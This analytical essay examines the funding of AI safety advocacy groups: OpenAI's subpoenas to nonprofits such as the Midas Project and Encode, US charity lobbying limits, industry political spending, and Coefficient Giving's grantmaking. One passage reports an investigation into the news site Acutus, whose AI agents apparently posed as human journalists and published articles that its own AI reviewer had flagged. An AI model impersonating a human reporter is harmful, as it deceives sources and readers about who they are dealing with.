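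Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. But it was scattered across several years of lawsuits, articles and social media posts. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were then deciding whether to let the restructuring go ahead, and their staff could now read the material in an afternoon. Johnston also had confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to OpenAI, who had to trust him to protect their names.

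The report's influence on the outcome is doubtful. In May, a month before the report came out, OpenAI dropped its original plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. The report urged OpenAI to keep its caps on investors' profits, but the restructured company has none.

Midas also organised an open letter with seven questions for OpenAI about the restructuring. More than 10,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees. So when OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed the group, it held private information about signatories as well as sources.

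### Two subpoenas of fifteen pages

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In American civil cases, lawyers for either side can issue one to an outsider without asking a judge, and an outsider who objects has to negotiate or go to court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, was suing it over its move towards profit. He also owned a competitor, xAI.

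On the evening of 19 August 2025 Johnston was travelling in California when his roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal documents. Two 15-page subpoenas then arrived by email, one addressed to Midas and one to Johnston personally (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI wanted to know who had funded Midas, when and how much, and wanted every document and message Midas had about OpenAI's governance and structure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Johnston said this included all communications with journalists, legislators, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Full compliance would have shown OpenAI which of its former employees had talked to Johnston in confidence.

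By mid-October at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Besides Midas, those that came forward were:

- the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes grants in the Bay Area and had petitioned California's attorney general about the restructuring
- Encode, which had supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law
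- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI
- Ekō, a campaign group that targets large corporations
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which opposed the restructuring

OpenAI asked several of the groups it subpoenaed about matters that had little to do with Musk. It asked Encode for documents on SB 53, and reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents on two other Californian bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's conversion. The Tech Oversight Project had published "The OpenAI Files" jointly with Midas but had not reported receiving a subpoena by then, so the report alone can't explain which groups OpenAI chose.

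### OpenAI's account

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. Kwon said that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had taken Musk's side by filing a brief in the case. He suggested that Musk might also be behind the other groups, since they too had opposed the restructuring. Futurism reports that Kwon found it suspicious that Midas had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued.

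The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, who said the groups kept dodging the question of who funded them and that the public should know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors.

Some of this is reasonable. OpenAI had countersued Musk in April 2025, accusing him of a campaign of harassment, and proof that he was secretly paying its critics would have supported that claim. Musk had given $10 million to one of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. Kwon was also roughly right about the dates. Musk first sued at the end of February 2024, and Johnston's reply that Midas had existed for nineteen months puts its start in March. But a group can form soon after a lawsuit for many reasons, and Midas had criticised Musk's company as harshly as OpenAI.

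Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk if OpenAI had asked. He also pointed out that Midas's public tax return showed an income of less than $75,000 in 2024. That was weaker evidence than he suggested, because such returns don't have to name donors and this one didn't cover 2025, when Midas did its main work on OpenAI. A litigant also can't simply accept a critic's word. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

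But OpenAI could have obtained a formal answer about Musk with a one-page subpoena. None of its arguments explains why it needed to know what Midas had told journalists, or what Encode had said about SB 53. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that even the question of Musk's funding had little apparent relevance to the lawsuit, because the suspected links were so speculative. One piece of evidence for a link to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was that its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the company had named it after the street's former name.

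Johnston suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to bury its critics in paperwork while the attorneys general were deciding. That fits the timing and breadth of the demands, but he had no direct evidence of the motive, and lawyers in large cases often ask for far more than they expect to get. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", while agreeing that Musk was out to get the company. His criticism of the tactic counts for more than the same complaint from a recipient, because he worked for OpenAI and had nothing to gain from making it.

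### What the courts decided

In August 2025 a judge in the Musk case who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering, having seen how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. On 29 August, ten days after the subpoenas reached Midas, a magistrate judge blocked further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta had played in it, ruling that the subject would have to wait, as Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. OpenAI still served another subpoena on the Future of Life Institute on 2 October.

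Neither step settled what Midas had to hand over, and no public ruling on its own subpoenas is known. Lawyers told Johnston that the demands were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. By October 2025 he had avoided producing everything, for the time being.

The lawsuit ended in May 2026. A nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that the verdict left open whether Musk's claims were right, and that he intended to appeal. The funding of OpenAI's critics therefore played no part in OpenAI's win. OpenAI could not have known that in August 2025, but the nonprofits still bore the burden of the search.

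### What a subpoena costs a small group

A group that receives such a demand needs a lawyer whether it complies or resists. Grimmelmann thought both would cost about the same, since complying means searching all the group's records and writing detailed answers, and resisting means going to court. Encode, which then had three employees, found lawyers who worked for free, and its general counsel estimated that this saved thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. At $500 an hour, forty hours of a lawyer's time would cost $20,000, which is more than a quarter of Midas's 2024 income and two-thirds of what Johnston had said he needed to hire a second employee. OpenAI would hardly notice such a sum, and Grimmelmann suggested the company could have shown good faith by offering to pay it.

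Staff time is harder for a tiny group to replace than money. If Johnston spent four weeks finding a lawyer, searching his files and talking to the other recipients, Midas would lose about a twelfth of its only full-time employee's year. Those weeks would have fallen in the autumn of 2025, just before OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas had drawn attention away from the restructuring. Sources may also stop talking to a small watchdog after seeing a company demand its correspondence.

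Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. He told Field that the subpoena "kind of made us uninsurable" and called this another way of constraining speech. This account comes only from Johnston, and the publicity, which the groups encouraged, probably put insurers off as much as the subpoena did. But insurers normally ask applicants about legal demands, so keeping quiet might not have helped. Midas seems to have looked for cover only after the subpoena arrived. A watchdog that plans to publish confidential testimony about a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should buy insurance first, and a donor who worries about legal risk could pay the premium.

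The risk of being named may also frighten donors. Some institutions already thought Midas too risky to fund, and OpenAI was now asking for the names of those who had funded it anyway. A donor who works for an AI company or does business with one might reasonably stop giving. There is no public evidence that any of Midas's donors did, and the attention may have brought in new ones.

### Donor privacy and the case for disclosure

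The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project said they had no money or help of any kind from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI, according to The Verge's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). Under its written gift policy, Midas refuses direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, as well as gifts from their leaders, and may decline any other gift that could compromise its independence or appear to.

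This policy doesn't fully answer O'Leary's question. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made Midas's largest early grant, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn doesn't run Anthropic and the grant wasn't a corporate contribution, so Midas's policy allowed it. But Midas has monitored Anthropic and given it the highest grade of any company, a B-minus. That grade is modest and anyone can check it against the documents, but readers deserve to know about the connection.

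Watchdogs' own criticism also supports the case for disclosing their donors. "The OpenAI Files" criticised OpenAI's board members for potential conflicts of interest, and such criticism is awkward from a group that doesn't list its own donors. Companies sometimes fund their rivals' critics, as Google pointed out about Oracle's funding of the Campaign for Accountability.

The argument for donor privacy is that powerful people can use a list of names to harm those on it. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced violence. Nobody suggests that Midas's donors face such serious harm. Still, somebody who gives $50 to a watchdog has no influence over its findings, and OpenAI has no good use for the name. Donors also can't prepare for a lawsuit that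 exposes them years after they gave.

Both sides can get most of what they need if a group publishes the names of its large donors before any company asks. Other American nonprofits already do this. Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, names everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, lists gifts of $10,000 or more with their dates and amounts, and updates the list every month. However, it lets donors whose identity it knows stay anonymous on request, which weakens the list because the donors with the most to hide are the most likely to ask.

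These thresholds are too high for a group as small as Midas was early on. A $9,000 gift would have been at least 12 percent of its 2024 income, yet Niskanen's rule would leave it out. A small watchdog could instead name anyone who supplies more than 5 percent of its income, a threshold of at most about $3,750 for Midas in 2024. It could also say which of those donors hold shares in AI companies. That would fully meet O'Leary's stated concern and leave OpenAI no excuse to ask for the small donors. It would not meet OpenAI's other demands, because no principle of donor transparency covers conversations with journalists, legislators or former employees.

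### Midas in 2026

The group has grown since the subpoenas, but it is unclear by how much. In *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi*, Woodhouse announced a new job making YouTube videos for Midas, so Johnston has at least one paid colleague. According to The Midas Project's home page, most participants in its campaigns are still unpaid volunteers and the group relies on donations from the public, but the page names no donors. Midas doesn't seem to have published an income figure for any year after 2024. One supporter's online appeal for Midas and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had raised $490 from five people by November 2026, so the money for new staff must come from somewhere else.

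Midas still tracks changes to companies' safety policies, now on a dashboard called Watchtower, and writes up breaches in Model Republic, a newsletter about the AI industry and the politics around it. Midas lists Model Republic among its projects, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes Midas as the newsletter's operator.

Its best-known investigation, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026), began in April 2026 after a "Michael Chen" from a news site called Acutus emailed Encode to request an interview, offering only written questions. Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through software that detects AI-written text, which marked 69 percent as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. He then read the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers and found a form for suggesting questions to an AI interviewer.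 A public address on the site also returned records of its automated editing. In those records, an AI reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but Acutus had published them anyway.

Johnston also traced business links from Acutus to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation and gets most of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The links run through a public-relations firm that lists a consultancy close to the fund as a client. Landymore calls them circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, which is fair, since nobody has produced evidence of a payment from the fund to Acutus. The evidence that software wrote most of Acutus's articles is much stronger. The whole investigation needed only one person who could read website code and company client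 lists.

One reader praised the investigation but complained that Model Republic's "about" page named no author and did not say where its money came from. Midas did not hide its connection with the newsletter, and Johnston had signed the article. But a newsletter that exposes an anonymous news site with undisclosed backers should name its owner and main donors on its "about" page.

Midas has not said publicly who pays for its legal defence. The insurers' refusals suggest that it depends on donations, unpaid lawyers or both, and free help is easier to find for a case in the news than for a private legal threat over a draft report. Johnston described his subpoena as nearly identical to Encode's, so the seven recipients could have shared the cost of one law firm to draft most of their objections. If the first set cost $20,000 and each adaptation $5,000, the total would be $50,000, compared with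 $140,000 for seven separate defences. Each group would still need its own advice about its sources. A foundation that finds adversarial watchdogs too risky to fund directly could pay into a common defence fund, with much less risk to its reputation.

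## Encode and the grassroots groups: paying for lobbying under charity law

Encode, which received much the same subpoena as Midas, had three people when it helped pass SB 53, California's AI transparency law (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). The work required people who knew how a legislature works, rather than computing power or access to models. American tax law makes such people harder to pay for than researchers.

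SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage the risks of their most capable models. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of a late version of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, says in a press release that companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal serious risks.

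### What the three employees had to know

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. Sponsors usually suggest wording to the author's staff, find witnesses, gather letters of support and answer objections. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

Wiener told Lawfare that his first AI safety bill, SB 1047, grew out of conversations with people who worried that the state was relying on non-binding pledges from AI companies. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had worked on SB 1047 with Wiener and Encode while at another group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Encode's *Nathan Calvin* lists a law degree from Stanford and a year with the US Senate Judiciary Committee. So Calvin already knew Wiener, the likely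 opponents and the arguments that had defeated SB 1047, which a talented newcomer would have needed a year or two to learn.

Drafting the bill required legal skill and some technical knowledge. Too broad a definition of a large developer would have given start-ups a reason to oppose it, and Encode stressed in its press release that the bill covered only a small number of well-resourced companies. A definition that was too narrow could have stopped covering a developer as the technology changed, so an early version allowed the attorney general to update it, as the California State Assembly's first analysis explains.

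Labour groups, civil-society organisations, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported SB 53, though they presumably did not all want the same bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature changed it.

The legislature did amend the bill. According to the later California State Assembly analysis, the amendments stopped local governments from regulating frontier models. They also let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only inside the company, and send the state confidential summaries instead. The amendments had gone into print late the previous week, and according to the analysis, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A group with nobody free to read the new text that weekend could have been defending an outdated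 version of the bill.

The second concession was a loss for watchdogs like Midas, which can grade only what companies publish. The sponsors evidently thought the rest of the bill was still worth passing. To make that judgement, advocates need to know how many votes a bill has and what its author will accept, which they learn mostly by working on earlier bills.

OpenAI also lobbied on SB 53. Encode says OpenAI suggested exempting companies already covered by federal or international frameworks, according to *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over Alleged Intimidation of Small AI Policy Nonprofit* (2025), fundsforNGOs' summary of Goldman's article. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" when OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said the company had "worked to improve the bill". By August 2026, after its own cybersecurity incidents, OpenAI was publicly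 supporting SB 53 and asking California to add to it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of SB 53 is due to Encode. Two other sponsors worked on it, a leading developer supported it, and the bill followed recommendations from experts the governor had appointed. Wiener might well have passed something similar without Encode. The case also shows how much three employees can do when they work with others who have their own lawyers and lobbyists.

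### Encode's staff and income in 2026

Encode has since grown to ten people, according to its website: its founder, Sneha Revanur, two co-executive directors, two lawyers, three policy advisers, a director of California policy in Sacramento and an operations associate. The group has technical knowledge, since an earlier team page lists a senior colleague with a computer science degree who had held technical jobs at NASA and Deloitte, but none of the ten has the job of testing AI systems.

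Ten employees at the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for a policy analyst would cost $1.5 million a year. METR would pay about the same for three researchers at the top of its advertised range. Policy staff are cheaper than researchers, and groups can reuse some of their work in later campaigns. Encode says it went on to help pass New York's RAISE Act, which makes developers report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the Illinois law on yearly audits.

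Funding for lobbying has to last, however, because a donor who paid for the SB 53 campaign and then stopped would have left nobody to defend the law. Encode also runs a coalition against attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. One such attempt failed, but in June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives presented a draft of nearly 300 pages that would turn the most ambitious state rules into federal law and override many other state laws in exchange. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls this the industry's long-standing request.

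Encode names seven funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but does not disclose how much each gave. It refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of the top AI companies. This rule is looser than METR's and, like Midas's, allows money from early Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn.

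### What charity law allows

Under US tax law, a section 501(c)(3) charity can offer its donors a tax deduction but may lobby only within limits. A section 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation may lobby without limit for its purposes, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

Under these rules, lobbying covers only attempts to influence legislation. Encode's arguments to state attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring would not count, and neither would a study of how well companies test their models. Direct lobbying means telling legislators or their staff to support or oppose a bill, or urging the organisation's own members to do so. Grassroots lobbying means urging the general public to contact legislators about a bill.

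By default, lobbying must not become a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a limit that has no exact definition. A charity can instead choose a fixed spending limit under section 501(h) by filing the one-page Form 5768 at any time (Political Law Briefing, 2026). Private foundations and churches can't make this choice (IRS, *Measuring lobbying activity*).

The limit depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", which are nearly everything it spends. Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* excludes only investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs. A charity may spend on lobbying:

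- 20 percent of the first $500,000
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of anything above that, up to a total limit of $1 million

For a charity that spends $2 million, the four steps give $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $25,000, a total of $250,000. Grassroots lobbying may use up to a quarter of this, or $62,500. The same arithmetic for other sizes shows how the allowance shrinks in relation to the budget:

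| Yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Most it may spend on appeals to the public | Limit as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | $62,500 | 12.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2% |

A charity that goes over its limit pays a tax of 25 percent on the excess. If the $2 million charity spent $290,000 on lobbying, it would owe $10,000. A charity that keeps spending more than one and a half times its limit can lose its tax exemption.

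The limit is generous for a small group. With $250,000, the $2 million charity could pay one policy analyst for a full year and another for eight months to do nothing but lobby. Rose Foundation's *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021) points out that volunteers' time doesn't count towards the limit, because it costs nothing. A charity with 500 volunteers phoning their legislators might have to count only the cost of organising them. The grassroots allowance is much tighter for anyone who wants to advertise, because $62,500 would hardly pay for a serious television campaign in one American city.

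The rules for private foundations are the bigger obstacle. A foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying owes a penalty tax on it. It may give a charity unrestricted money, and the charity may spend some of that on lobbying within its own limit. It may also support a project that includes lobbying, if the grant is no more than the project's non-lobbying costs. If a study of AI laws has a budget of $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000 without owing the tax.

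This gives unrestricted grants a second advantage for policy groups, besides flexibility. A group whose grants are all restricted to research may have a legal lobbying allowance of $250,000 but no money it can spend on lobbying. Many foundations are more cautious than the law requires and forbid grantees to use any of their money for lobbying.

### Pairing a charity with an advocacy organisation

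Some groups work within the limits by setting up two organisations. The charity uses tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants for research and public education. Its sister organisation, set up under section 501(c)(4), lobbies with money from donors who don't need the deduction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin worked on SB 1047, is the advocacy partner of a research charity, the Center for AI Safety. The two organisations can share an office and employees, but staff have to record how they divide their time, and the sister must pay its share of salaries and rent so that the charity doesn't subsidise unlimited lobbying with deductible money.

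A sister organisation costs money to run every year. Suppose a second board, bank account, tax return and audit, with some legal advice, cost $60,000. That is a fifth of the sister's income if it raises $300,000, and 5 percent if it raises $1.2 million. A charity that spends $2 million can already use $250,000 for lobbying, so a sister that raises only $300,000 about doubles the money available. Setting one up makes little sense for a group of three people unless a donor has already promised the money.

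Raising money for the sister organisation is also harder. Suppose a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to a charity, but nothing on gifts to an advocacy organisation. A gift that costs the donor $65,000 then provides $100,000 to the charity but only $65,000 to the advocacy organisation. The larger difficulty is that many rich people have already put their giving money into foundations, which cannot simply hand it over for lobbying. The field can therefore have plenty of money for research on AI laws but very little for getting them passed.

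Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* made much the same point in September 2026. It said that institutions tied to effective altruism have a lot of money and billionaires cover most of the obvious causes, but that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

### The grassroots groups

The grassroots groups say they have suffered most. On 25 November 2026 Vael Gates, who founded the campaign group Humans in Control and had worked full-time in grassroots advocacy, published *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a round-up of organisations that try to build public pressure for AI safety. Gates (2026) argues that they are "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, both as charities and as advocacy organisations. Gates thinks there may be little time left to slow AI down, so money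 given within weeks would help more than money given within months. Gates also argues that groups short of money put off ambitious plans because they fear closure.

The groups wrote most of their own entries, and the post warns that nobody independently verified their claims, so it is best read as a list of applicants. Gates has relevant experience and holds many of the views only lightly, but as a former organiser is likely to think well of organising.

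Grassroots groups have less money than METR, but that alone doesn't make them underfunded or show that another $100,000 would do more good with them. To judge whether it would, a donor needs to know what a group did with its last $100,000 and how many of the people it recruited were still active six months later. The number of meetings it held with legislators would also be a good measure, because the legislators could confirm them.

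Timing is one reason a donor could accept Gates's account of the finances and still decline to give. Gates argues that donors should hurry because grassroots work takes time, as does turning money into results. But if the opportunity is short, it may close before a new group has trained its volunteers. Money might produce results sooner at an organisation like Encode, which already has a lawyer in Washington and a director in Sacramento.

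Donors also have to choose between rival groups. PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, two of the better-known groups calling for a halt to AI development, recently had an acrimonious split, according to Astral Codex Ten, which sides with PauseAI Global. An outsider would have trouble judging who was right, and could find after a year that their donation had funded the dispute.

The greatest risk is to reputation. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat reportedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. In April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's home, and PauseAI condemned that as well. A protest group can't control everyone who agrees with it, and a foundation that also funds evaluators may fear that the companies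 will hold an incident against all its grantees.

Some people in the field doubt the approach itself. The field's main successes up to 2025, including President Biden's order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act, came from insiders who advised governments or worked in the companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that protests with carefully hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract only a limited number of people.

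But the insiders' successes have proved fragile. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the EU has delayed much of its AI law. Elected officials are less likely to undo a rule if voters would notice, which is a good argument for building public support. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate campaigners learned long ago not to let industry "set the narrative", but that some people in AI safety still regard certain developers as the good ones.

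In November 2026, voters in ten states decided local or state questions about data centres. In 44 of the 45 completed counts they chose new restrictions or rejected new projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. The protest groups never mobilised the public on nearly this scale. But most of those campaigns were about noise, electricity bills and the environment, and it is unclear how many of these voters would support a pause in AI development. Grassroots groups would be asking donors to fund an attempt to find out.

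### Money from the industry

The companies and their investors spend far more on politics than these groups do. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, the political fund backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, planned to spend $125 million in 2026.

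Some of the $180 million favours regulation, because the Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of the industry. Anthropic's money has gone to Public First Action, an advocacy organisation that wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, founded it, and it has its own linked PACs. Industry far outspends small charities that lobby on a few hundred thousand dollars. In elections, however, groups that wanted stronger rules had spent nearly $28 million by late June 2026, while groups that wanted lighter ones had spent $22 million, according to Transformer figures repeated in Fortune (2026).

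Neither side got much for its money. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had spent $50.7 million by the end of the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for a New York seat. The $21.3 million would pay Encode's ten imagined salaries for fourteen years. Fortune counted 35 elections in which AI companies got very little in return. Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

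Leicht argues that money for AI safety can do harm if it flows too narrowly and visibly, because it galvanises opponents, and that heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to stop talking about AI. He thinks only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington can absorb large gifts, and that they have reasons to guard their position. If he is right, funding several new groups with different politics would be a better use of the next $20 million than another advertising campaign. The new groups would also be easier targets for the attacks now common in Washington, where David Sacks has called organisations tied to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

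### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Press reports of Anthropic's first gift were misleading about its terms. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million for Public First Action, which Bloomberg Government reported that day under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A week later, Public First Action's Democratic arm, which Bloomberg Government described as backed by Anthropic, began spending $450,000 to help Bores. When Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, it said that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work, and that its money could not be used to influence the election of any candidate.

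By its own account, the company did not pay for the New York campaign, but its chief executive may have helped to. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally donated in May to the linked super PAC, which can spend the money for or against candidates.

The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose Public First Action would have spent $10 million of other donors' money on public education. Once Anthropic pays for the education, the organisation can move that $10 million to its election work without breaking any promise. If it would have spent nothing on education, Anthropic's gift frees no money for elections and does add to the public debate. Public First Action could show which is the case by publishing how much of its other income it spends on education.

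Donor concentration is easier to estimate. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied no more than a quarter of that. After its second gift, its share could have been as high as 40 percent, or lower if other donors had kept giving. Either way, Public First Action fails the test of financial independence from Anthropic.

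It may not matter much for a group that campaigns for laws, since nobody relies on such a group for impartial findings as they do on METR. Anthropic's stated aims also go well beyond SB 53. It wants governments to verify developers' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and be able to slow or block dangerous models. A company trying to weaken regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. But Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, and it is unlikely to make a large gift to a campaign to stop it training its next model.

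Encode worked for SB 53, which Anthropic also supported. A developer's support probably made the bill harder to dismiss as hostile to the industry. Encode takes no corporate money, so Anthropic could not have cut Encode's funding if the company had stopped supporting the bill.

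## Coefficient Giving and donors whose wealth comes from AI

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of groups that work on catastrophic risks from AI. In August 2026, it committed more to AI safety in an average four days than the $40 million Anthropic gave Public First Action in two gifts. Most of the money belongs to wealthy donors for whom Coefficient finds and recommends grants, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient.

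Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that there was "really no infrastructure for donors like us" when the couple began. So they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a research staff whose advice other donors could use too. According to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including malaria and farm animal welfare, and more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

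Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A three-year grant presumably counts in full in its first year, so grantees will spend the billion over several years. In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to triple. A group planning three years ahead therefore can't rely much on its main donor's forecasts.

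### How Coefficient finds, sizes and renews grants

A Coefficient grantmaker described three ways that grants come about in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026. Some groups apply, often in response to an open call. Past grantees seek renewals, and staff try to expand the best of them. Sometimes staff decide that an organisation should exist and recruit someone to found it.

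Coefficient's call for work on AI governance, *Request for Proposals*, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants started with a form meant to take less than an hour and typically heard back within three weeks. Coefficient has since closed the call because it could not both run it and recruit founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Small policy groups that nobody at Coefficient knows have lost their easiest way to seek its funding.

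Berger's letter explains the principle behind the size of grants, which is that each additional dollar should do about as much good in one place as in another. If it doesn't, Coefficient should move money to where it does more. Suppose an evaluator asks for $3 million for testing that nobody else does and $2 million for a magazine. A grantmaker who followed this principle would refuse the $2 million if another group could do more good with it, even if the magazine were good.

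In global health, Coefficient can estimate how many years of healthy life a grant will save. It has no such measure for a catastrophe that may never happen, so the size of an AI grant depends much more on the judgement of the person who investigates it. That person now typically needs active approval from only one colleague. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. In 2026 it made more grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks than in all previous years combined. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

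Staff time now limits the giving more than money does. The recruiting post predicted that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. One commenter, who had sometimes chosen grants for another fund, found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker gave several general reasons why a good group might still be short:

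- It wants more varied donors, and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".
- Its extra plans are worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue.

Only the second reason reflects badly on the group's plans, but another donor who sees that Coefficient has not given more may assume that Coefficient looked and wasn't impressed. A dominant donor's backlog can therefore also reduce what a group raises from other donors.

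Coefficient's renewals can be generous, and it encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets, with more for computing power and for salaries that can compete with those at companies. Higher pay helps a grantee recruit from AI developers, but if 500 people across the field each got another $100,000 a year and none of them would have left without it, donors would spend an extra $50 million a year without adding anyone. Groups that Coefficient doesn't fund must match the higher salaries or lose their technologists.

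### Project Tailwind

Coefficient opened its search for founders to the public in September 2026 with Project Tailwind. It pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders, uses talent scouts, and holds pitch days with other organisations, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*. The sums and periods appear in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

- Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million let a founder develop an idea and gather a team over 9 to 18 months.
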